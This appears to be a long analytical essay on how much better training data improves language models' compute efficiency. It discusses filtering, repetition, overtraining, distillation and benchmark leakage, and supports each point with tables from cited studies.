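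Models trained with the same recipe on the older web datasets scored similarly. Li and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on Core, the same 22 tasks that Karpathy used for nanochat, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy. The models scored 34.2 when trained on C4, 35.0 on Dolma, 35.3 on RedPajama and 36.9 on RefinedWeb. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of these datasets are within about 3× of one another in compute efficiency, so a developer who swapped one ordinary web corpus for another would have gained little.

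Some curation methods made models worse. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 on Core when trained on cleaned web text. Keeping only the pages that other pages link to most lowered the score to 26.1, and removing pages with similar content lowered it to 27.1, while the successful classifier raised it to 30.2. The two methods that lowered the score account for the multipliers below 1×, although both were based on reasonable ideas about what good text looks like.

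Whether a change helps at all can depend on the starting dataset. Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code, which most developers consider high-quality. This raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points, but lowered that of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2. DCLM-Baseline's classifier had apparently already selected web text that was more useful for these tests.

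DatologyAI chose RedPajama as a baseline because it is minimally curated, which is a sensible way to see the full effect of its method. But BeyondWeb's advantage over Nvidia's free dataset is 2.7×, so most of the 7.7× advantage over RedPajama is available to anyone who downloads Nvidia's data. Part of the 7.7× also comes from selection rather than rewriting, because DatologyAI started from a high-quality subset of DCLM text.

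### Converting points into compute

Researchers often have two scores from the same budget and want to express the difference as compute. If one model leads by g points, and scores rise by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, then

multiplier = 10^(g/s)

Suppose better data adds 3 points to a test score. On a test where tenfold compute adds 5 points, that gain matches the gain from about 4× as much compute (10^(3/5)). On a test where tenfold compute adds only 2 points, the same 3 points match the gain from about 32× as much (10^(3/2)). The second multiplier may be eight times larger only because extra compute helps very little on that test, not because the data is better.

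Li and colleagues published enough scores to try this on real datasets. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that nanochat once used.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu, 140 billion tokens | FineWeb-Edu, 280 billion | DCLM-Baseline, 140 billion | DCLM-Baseline, 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 38.7 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
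| MMLU | 26.3 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 50.8 |
| All 53 tasks | 22.1 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 31.8 |

In every row, DCLM-Baseline did better with 140 billion tokens than FineWeb-Edu did with 280 billion. Even without a formula, this shows that the multiplier is at least 2× at this model size.

A more precise figure requires extrapolation, and the same twelve scores support several defensible estimates. On Core, doubling the tokens added 3.2 points for FineWeb-Edu. At that rate, it would need another 2.2 doublings to reach DCLM-Baseline's 48.9, for a multiplier of 4.6×. The same calculation gives 2.3× on MMLU and 8.2× on all 53 tasks. We could instead estimate how much compute DCLM-Baseline needs to match FineWeb-Edu's best scores. DCLM-Baseline's scores rose faster, so this gives only 2.1× to 2.7×, depending on the test.

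The rate s also changes along a single curve, because scores level off as a model approaches the limit of a test. BeyondWeb's figures imply that its 8-billion-parameter model scored about 56.6% after 23 billion tokens, 61.1% after 66 billion and 63.7% after 180 billion. That is about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens for the first stretch and 6 for the second. A lead of 3 points is therefore equivalent to training on 2× as many tokens at the first rate and over 3× as many at the second. In Apple's largest runs, the model trained on unselected text answered 94.5% of the questions correctly on SciQ, a science quiz. On a test like that, matching a tiny improvement from curation may take an enormous amount of extra compute, or may be impossible with any amount.

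Noise also affects the multiplier more when the curve is flatter. A chance difference of 1.4 points changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.9 when tenfold compute adds 5 points, but by a factor of 5 when tenfold compute adds only 2 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not explore the variation between runs sufficiently. The Apple researchers estimated it by training on one dataset ten times, and they derived their multipliers from curves fitted to 53 models per dataset, so a lucky run probably affects their numbers less.

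### One dataset, many multipliers

Even a perfectly measured multiplier applies only to the test behind it. When the Apple researchers compared their selected pages with Nvidia's unselected pool, they found a multiplier of 10.4× on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 5.2× on MMLU and 1.8× on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They suggest that facts are concentrated in particular pages, which a filter can find, while practice with pronouns is spread across almost all text. (Their filter also looked for pages resembling these very benchmarks, which raises the separate question of what such gains are worth.)

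Magic's report has an even wider range. Its reference point is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. The model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, according to NVIDIA, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The formula 6ND, which multiplies six by the parameters used per token and the number of training tokens, gives about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Magic says it matched this model with roughly 50 times less compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million.

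Magic measured loss on recent research papers and on private code that it had kept out of training. Its multipliers over V4 Pro were 21× on mathematics papers, 29× on physics, 48× on engineering and 120× on computer science. Small differences in loss change these figures a lot. On mathematics papers, Magic's last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss from 0.367 to 0.342 bits per byte of text, so a difference of 0.01 would change the multiplier by a factor of about 2.5.

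The reported gain also depends on which model is used for comparison. On step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, Magic's multiplier was 127× over V4 Pro but 15× over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote those solutions, so developers that trained on more text of that kind may have an advantage on this test.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of data, because Magic credits "tens of changes across model architecture, optimizer, training objective, and data curation" and doesn't say how much each contributed. But Magic used the same architecture and optimizer for every subject, so these can't easily explain why the multiplier for computer science is almost six times the one for mathematics. The difference between the two companies' training data is a more likely reason, although the loss may also respond differently to compute in each subject. Magic wants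 to automate coding and AI research, and chose its text accordingly. DeepSeek put more emphasis on multilingual data, much of which would do little to improve results on computer science papers.

Magic also tested subjects it had given low priority, such as local news, sports and facts about notable people. It plots these results beside those for software and AI research, on a scale where a value below 1 means the best open model is more efficient. Reporting both is good practice because a developer can raise the multiplier on some subjects by spending less of the training budget on others. An average over only the favoured subjects would make this trade-off look like a general gain in efficiency.

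### Strict filters run out of text

DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the raw pool. That is enough for the experiments above but not for a frontier model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 41 trillion tokens, so a developer who used only DCLM-Baseline would have to train on it about 11 times.

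*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that the gain from filtering depends on how long a model is trained. It tested models that learn to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs in which the caption fitted the image best. When models processed 128 million examples in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million examples, models trained on the whole pool did better. By then, the filtered models had seen each example about 35 times.

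Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal by assuming that an example loses value each time the model sees it. They describe how quickly a set of examples reduces error with a number b, which after k repeats falls to

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Filtered data starts with a high b, but a small dataset repeats sooner and loses its advantage. The same filter can therefore have a multiplier above 1 in a small run and below 1 in a large one. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossover might come later with a bigger pool, since their models learn by comparing examples with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset.

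Repetition may also harm language models less than this suggests. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. When the model was instead trained on a tenth as much distinct text, repeated ten times, its Core score fell from 55.0 to 48.9. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters during training and so discourages memorisation, raised it to 52.3. With this adjustment, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass through the dataset it came from, which is ten times larger.

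So a developer facing 11 passes might still prefer the strict filter. But Fang and colleagues tested this at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and they expect the approach to stop working when data is much scarcer than compute. A few passes through the larger dataset would then probably be better.

Repetition isn't the only reason to loosen a filter. The Apple researchers never repeated text in their scaling experiments, yet the best share of Nvidia's pool to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. They fitted the trend with

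share kept (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

which reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the size of today's largest runs. They caution that the formula may fail near 100%, and the trend was much weaker when they trained models of a fixed size for longer. Nvidia had also cleaned that pool already and rewritten part of it, so keeping everything in it is very different from training on the raw web.

### Do large models need clean data?

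Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw web, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each until further training stopped helping. With little compute, the raw sample gave the worst loss of the six. With enough compute, it gave the best loss for models with at least 330 million parameters. For a 15-million-parameter model, the raw sample never matched most of the filtered versions.

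More surprisingly, the larger models benefited from extra documents in which Mohri and colleagues had shuffled all the words. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to appear together. The team thinks a big enough model can learn this without confusing shuffled text with normal writing, but a small model doesn't have the capacity to keep the two apart.

This is good evidence that junk does less damage to large models, but weaker evidence against filtering. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so its models had to repeat the same text hundreds of times. Raw text also needed more training to overtake filtered text as the pool grew. With the 670-million-token pool, a billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass through it to overtake a model trained on moderately filtered text, but with a pool of 10 billion tokens it needed ten. Mohri and colleagues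 extrapolate that with all 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ FLOP, which they estimate is about 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs. They expect filtering to remain important until then whenever compute is the bottleneck.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) had argued for much stricter selection. Under a power law, reducing an error rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times more data, because most new examples teach the model little that it doesn't already know. Training only on the informative examples would make each one help more. In the paper's simple mathematical model, keeping a fixed share of the examples helps at first, but the error then returns to the same power law. Keeping a smaller and smaller share as the pool grows does better, and the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.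 This would change the shape of the scaling law, and the compute multiplier would grow without limit.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found signs of exponential gains from pruning data in image classifiers, but these gains depend on knowing which examples to keep. Most of the ten ranking methods it tested worked poorly on ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such methods generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is the range where the exponential gains should appear. It cites findings that most do worse there than choosing at random. The gains also require the pool of available data to grow much faster than the set of examples kept.

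Sorscher and colleagues recommend stricter filters as the pool grows, while Goyal and colleagues recommend looser ones as compute grows. Both can be right, because how strict a filter should be depends on how much text there is for each unit of compute. Developers of frontier models have been increasing compute faster than the web has been growing, so their situation is closer to the one Goyal and colleagues describe. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly concludes that quality filters for language models are mainly useful for discarding bad text at scale, and that a tiny "golden" subset isn't diverse enough to train on.

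There is some evidence that better data steepens the scaling curve for language models too. DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu on Core grew from 5.4 to 7.0 points when the number of tokens doubled, but this comparison rests on only four training runs. BeyondWeb's lead over Nvidia's rewritten text showed no trend as models got larger. It was 3.1 points at one billion parameters, 2.0 at three billion and 2.6 at eight billion.

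The clearest case is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed medical text from the training data to make models worse at medicine. The damage grew with scale because the filtering changed the slope, so loss on medical text fell more slowly as compute increased. For the largest models, removing individual medical tokens made progress on medical text over 7,000 times less efficient in compute. Removing whole documents, a blunter method, made it about 30 times less efficient.

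This is consistent with the results on raw web text. A raw crawl still contains all the useful pages, and a large model can learn from them despite the junk around them. But even a large model can't learn medicine from text that hardly mentions it. So the multiplier for removing junk should shrink as runs grow, while the multiplier for adding missing material should hold steady or increase. Most of Patel and Han's 12× comes from better filtering of web crawls, so most of that gain is the kind that should shrink.

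## Small models that match much larger ones

In 2023 Microsoft trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that wrote correct Python functions more often than StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion. Results like this are weaker evidence for better data than they seem, because developers can also get them by training a small model on far more text than usual (overtraining) or on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). Overtraining uses more training compute, and much of the apparent reduction in compute from distillation comes from not counting the stronger model's compute.

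### What overtraining can explain

Overtraining means training a model on far more than the compute-optimal 20 or so tokens per parameter, to get a small model that is cheap to run. According to the figures in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Meta used about 290 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 7B and Google used about 890 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this as using more training compute to make the finished model cheaper to run.

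The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough idea of how much a small model gains. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the part of Llama 3 8B's loss that more parameters or more text could remove is

406.4 / (8 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.175 + 0.084 = 0.259

Most of this comes from the model's small size. In a compute-optimal model with the same loss, shifting a little compute between parameters and tokens would not change the loss. That happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which makes the size term 0.117 and the data term 0.142. Solving for N and D gives about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a larger model and much less text.

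| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Compute-optimal match, published constants | 26 billion | 2.3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Compute-optimal match, corrected constants | 34 billion | 0.64 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Llama 3 8B performs like a model three or four times its size, but Meta used between two and five and a half times as much compute to train it. Overtraining raises ability per parameter but lowers ability per unit of training compute, so it can't explain why a model does well on the second measure.

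The extra training can still be a sensible use of compute overall. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so by the corrected constants, the 8-billion-parameter model makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 11 trillion tokens for users.

The same arithmetic explains much of the shrinkage in models since GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-3 among the models that were too large for the number of tokens they were trained on. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that a 41-billion-parameter model trained on 0.78 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with about 60% of the compute. It also predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model, 22 times smaller than GPT-3, would nearly match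 it if trained on 15 trillion tokens of the same text, with a loss of 2.02 against GPT-3's 2.01. Roughly a factor of four of that reduction comes from correcting GPT-3's excessive size and another factor of five from overtraining, neither of which requires better text.

These are extrapolations, because the models used to fit the formula trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 30 times that. The formula also limits what overtraining can do, because the size term doesn't shrink as the model gets more text. With the corrected constants, a model below about 6 billion parameters could never match GPT-3's loss on the same kind of text. With the published constants, the limit is 1.4 billion. If a model much smaller than the limit does as well as GPT-3, something other than the number of tokens must have changed.

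### The same compute, five years apart

Comparing models trained with similar compute removes the advantage that overtrained models get from extra compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million H100 hours for training the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 210,000 hours come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula 6ND gives about the same for GPT-3.

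GPT-3 answered about 44% of MMLU questions correctly, and gpt-oss-20b answers 80% to 85%. Epoch AI's estimate of 2× to 5× a year is based on how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's older models. Compounded over five years, that is roughly 30× to 3,000×.

Better data is only one of the possible causes. GPT-3's poor balance between parameters and training text accounts for a factor of about 1.6, by the calculation above. gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture of experts, which uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from that design at about 2×. Dividing out both factors still leaves roughly 10× to 1,000×. The true remainder may be larger, because gpt-oss-20b is heavily overtrained. If nearly all its compute went into pretraining, it processed about 14 trillion tokens.

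OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b to reason in writing before it answers, which GPT-3 never learned to do. Users can set how long it reasons. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest raises its MMLU score only from 80.4% to 85.3%, so long reasoning explains little of its lead over GPT-3. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the same change raises its score from 42.1% to 92.1%, with no difference in training. Comparing models on AIME could therefore make a large gain from extra computation during answering look like a gain from training.

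The remainder is some combination of better text, post-training and smaller changes to the training recipe. OpenAI describes a dataset of "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The model card doesn't mention a teacher model, but it also doesn't give the source of the text, so distillation may account for part of the remainder too.

### The phi models

Microsoft built the phi models to test how much a model could gain from better data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most code on the web teaches programming badly, because much of it depends on other files, sets up menus or buries its logic in long undocumented functions. The researchers wanted training text more like a good textbook.

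The phi-1 team began with 35 billion tokens of Python code and discussion. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their value to a student, and the team trained a small classifier on those ratings to pick out about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote a little under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. The team trained phi-1 on this mixture for about eight passes, then for a few more hours on 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, which GPT-3.5 also wrote.

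Filtering alone raised a 350-million-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 12.2% to 17.7%. The model reached the higher score after training on about 75 billion tokens of filtered code, whereas its score on unfiltered code levelled off after about 200 billion. This implies a compute multiplier of at least 2.7×, and perhaps an infinite one, since more training on unfiltered code had stopped helping. Adding the textbooks to the filtered code raised the score to 20.1%.

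Before training on the exercises, the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1 scored 29% on HumanEval. CodeGen-Mono, from 2022, scored about the same with 16.1 billion parameters and roughly 140 times the training compute. Training on the exercises raised phi-1's score to 51%, above StarCoder's 34%. More than 20 points therefore came from a small set of problems in the same format as the test, which is why other researchers suspected that phi-1 had been trained specifically for HumanEval.

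The follow-up, phi-1.5, is a better test of where the gains came from. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) kept phi-1's architecture and added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks on science, daily life and common sense. They also trained two other models of the same size, one only on filtered web pages and code and the other on a mixture of all these sources.

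| Test (% correct) | Web only, 1.3B | phi-1.5, mostly synthetic, 1.3B | Mixture, 1.3B | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 43.4 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 45.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
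| HumanEval (programming) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 | 12.8 |

Phi-1.5 used about 70 times less compute than Llama 2 7B, estimated with the formula 6ND. It did far better at mathematics and programming, though it solved the mathematics problems by writing code. It did clearly worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, and the synthetic text gave it no advantage over web pages on HellaSwag. A single multiplier for phi-1.5 would hide these differences between abilities.

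The gpt-oss models show a similar pattern. At the highest reasoning setting, the 20b model scores 91.7% on the 2025 AIME, close to the 120b model's 92.5%, but on a set of difficult health conversations it scores 10.8% to the larger model's 30.0%. OpenAI says the smaller model lags on knowledge-heavy questions because of its size. A small network may be able to learn a method as well as a large one but have less room for facts.

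The phi-1.5 results also suggest that filtering contributed much less than synthetic text. Falcon-RW, a model of the same size, trained on the web dataset before Microsoft filtered it further. The filtered web-only model beat Falcon-RW by 1 point on HellaSwag and 5 on ARC-Challenge, and roughly tied with it on WinoGrande. Replacing most of the web text with synthetic text added another 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 13 on WinoGrande. These comparisons are imperfect because the web-only model also trained on code, and Microsoft's report doesn't give how long it trained.

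The phi results could be evidence for better data or for distillation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* treats the phi models as an example of distilling larger models into smaller ones. Gunasekar and colleagues instead emphasise the textbook style of the data, and their view has some independent support. DatologyAI got its gains in BeyondWeb by having small language models rewrite web pages, so the format of the text must matter to some extent even when the model writing it isn't especially capable. But nobody outside Microsoft can repeat the original phi experiment exactly, because the team withheld some details of how it generated the text.

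Later phi models are even harder to interpret. Phi-3-mini, from 2024, combined synthetic data with heavy overtraining. It had 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or almost 900 per parameter.

### Distillation and the missing compute

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one word that came next. In the classic form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible word. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence with a word missing after "the beginning of a beautiful". The teacher rated "day" and "life" as likely and gave some probability to "future", "story" and "world". The student learns from all of these, so it gets more information from each token. Phi used a looser form, in which the teacher writes text and the student trains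 on it in the ordinary way.

DistilBERT had 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than its teacher BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests (77.0 against 79.5). It trained on the same Wikipedia articles and books as BERT, so better text can't explain its performance. Epoch AI cites it as having needed only 3% of BERT's compute, but this figure seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later model that trained for much longer than BERT. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT for about 720 GPU-hours and compared this with RoBERTa's 24,576.

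DistilBERT also started with weights copied from half of BERT's layers, so it inherited some of BERT's training directly. When the team started it from random weights instead, its score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed the part of training that matched BERT's probabilities.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out what a full account of the compute should include. With the usual approximations, for a student S and a teacher T,

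C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The total compute behind a distilled small model includes training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Published training compute for a small model normally includes only the first.

Training and running the larger "teacher" models can take far more compute than training the small "student" model. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B learned partly from the predictions of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025). Training a model with a billion parameters takes about 6 billion operations per token, while running both teachers takes about 156 billion. If Meta ran the teachers on every token, this took about 26 times as much compute as training the student. Training the two teachers on 15 trillion tokens each had already taken about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train the student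 on more than 1,000 trillion tokens.

Phi-1 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. A model of that size would have used about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the 1.2 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises, as much as phi-1's own pretraining. Counting that compute would halve phi-1's compute advantage over CodeGen-Mono. Also counting a GPT-3-sized training run for GPT-3.5 would eliminate the advantage, because that run took more compute than training CodeGen-Mono.

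Busbridge and colleagues tested whether distillation still saves compute when the teacher's compute is counted. They trained students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the same collection of web text for students and teachers. When they didn't count the compute for training or running the teacher, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, where ordinary training caught up. That amount was higher for larger students. When they counted the compute for training the teacher, ordinary training always gave the lower loss for a single student. Making the teacher stronger improved the student only up to a point, after which the student got worse.

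Distillation can still save compute, since one teacher can train many students, and companies usually build the teacher to sell access to it anyway. The experiments measured loss, not skills such as mathematics, where a teacher's written explanations might help more than its word probabilities do. Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. Scher's estimate of catch-up progress can leave it out, but the first company to reach an ability usually has no teacher to copy. Students can sometimes beat their teachers at narrow skills, though. Phi-1 scored 51% on HumanEval, while its teacher, GPT-3.5, scored 47%.

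Falling prices are a poor guide to training efficiency for similar reasons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason models of a fixed quality have become more efficient to run. Overtraining also lowers the price. A developer could use both to make a model much cheaper to use without making it any cheaper to train from scratch.

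### Separating the three

The effects point in different directions depending on what one measures.

| Change | Ability per parameter | Ability per FLOP of the model's own training | Ability per FLOP including the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Higher | Lower | No teacher |
| Better human-written text | Higher | Higher | No teacher |
| Distillation | Higher | Usually higher | Lower for a single student, in Busbridge and colleagues' tests |

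The evidence suggests that training on more tokens is the largest single cause of the drop in model size since GPT-3, since the scaling law can account for most of a 22-fold reduction without any other change. Better data more plausibly explains gains at equal compute. The 2.7× gain from filtering code can be clearly attributed to the filtering, but it applies to one narrow skill. The much larger gains in the phi models came mostly from synthetic text, and nobody has measured how much of that was due to the textbook style and how much to knowledge taken from GPT-3.5.

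An experiment could measure how much better data helps small models. Researchers would train one architecture at several sizes and training budgets on four datasets: ordinary web pages, the best human-written pages, those best pages rewritten by a small model, and the same pages rewritten by a much stronger one. The gap between the first two would measure the value of filtering. Any further gain from the small model's rewrites would measure the value of a better format, and any gain beyond that from the stronger model's rewrites would be distillation. Training each version at 20 tokens per parameter and again at 1,000 would show how overtraining changes these gains. Researchers would need to report the results both with and without the compute used by the rewriting models.

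## When better data means data that resembles the test

Apple's researchers raised benchmark scores by choosing web pages that resembled the benchmarks. Other developers do something similar, but less directly, when they keep whichever filter gives the best scores. Some of the measured gain from data could therefore come from preparing models for the test.

Suppose a model is tested on school mathematics problems. It may have trained on the test questions and their answers, which researchers call leakage or contamination. It may have trained on thousands of other problems in the same style. Or it may have learned arithmetic from textbooks, which is useful far beyond the test. Leaked answers help only on the test itself. Training on similar problems is more useful the more closely the test resembles the work people want done.

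### Leaked questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a search for leaked benchmark questions in four base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other test questions word for word, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems and 80% of GSM8K's math problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and under 1%, respectively.

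When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. But this penalty is harsh, because a model that has memorised a question may also be able to solve it. The published figures imply that ERNIE scored about 86% on the GSM8K questions it didn't reproduce, compared with 91% on the whole test. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, the figures were 97% and 99%. Either leakage added only a few points, or ERNIE had also trained on the questions it didn't reproduce.

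Developers commonly remove training text that shares long strings of words with a test, but this misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded test questions. Scores rose on the original questions and on others from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. A model can therefore improve on questions it has never seen without learning much that is useful outside that benchmark.

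### New questions for old tests

Researchers can also check for leakage by writing new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems meant to match GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from language models. The new problems seemed no harder than the old ones, since people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

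The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Most of Phi-2's apparent advantage was real, since it lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

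Leakage probably explains only some of the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark or chose the version of a model that scored best on it.

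In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took problems from GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Beyond-AIME, a harder and less widely used set. They then had GPT-5 turn each problem into a program that varies the numbers and wording and calculates the new answer.

| Benchmark | Difficulty for these models | How widely it has circulated | Change in average score on new versions |
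|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very widely | +0.4 points |
| Beyond-AIME | Very hard | Much less widely | About zero |
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Widely | −14.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Widely, but for less time | About −7 points |

All 16 models did worse on rewritten AIME 2024 problems than on the originals. If rewriting simply made problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. Familiarity with the original problems is a better explanation, and it accounts for about a sixth of the average AIME 2024 score of 84.5%. In the failures that Cheng and colleagues describe, the models applied a step from the original solution where it no longer worked.

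Coding benchmarks may have the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a test on 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. This comparison had no control like Beyond-AIME, so some of the drop may have occurred because the changed tasks were harder.

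### The same practice for every model

Testing a model on new questions doesn't show how much it was trained on similar ones, because that training improves its scores on new questions too. To control for this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave every model the same additional training on such questions before testing it. They used 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them into those from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report adding question-and-answer text to pretraining or choosing training data based on benchmark scores.

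To compare old and new models at equal training compute C, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where r is the score from guessing, c marks the compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The newer models' lead, θ, was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead disappeared on both tests. The extra training also took little compute. By the formula 6ND, training a 7-billion-parameter model on three passes through the mathematics problems takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute that Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B.

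Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the format of the questions, which normally ask a model to choose a lettered answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, the newer models had no significant lead, even without extra training. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models led only when the questions used MMLU's lettered format. They were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

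The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because models trained on 600,000 worked problems learn mathematics as well as exam technique. The older models may have caught up by learning a useful skill that the newer ones had learned in pretraining. The estimate is also imprecise. A related regression put the newer models' remaining lead at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data can't rule out a lead of around 6 points.

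On some harder benchmarks, the newer models kept much of their lead.

| Benchmark | Share of the newer models' lead left after practice |
|---|---|
| MMLU and GSM8K | None detected |
| GPQA (science) and MuSR (reasoning) | None detected |
| BBH (reasoning) | About 60%, no longer statistically significant |
| MATH Level 5 (difficult mathematics) | About 67% |
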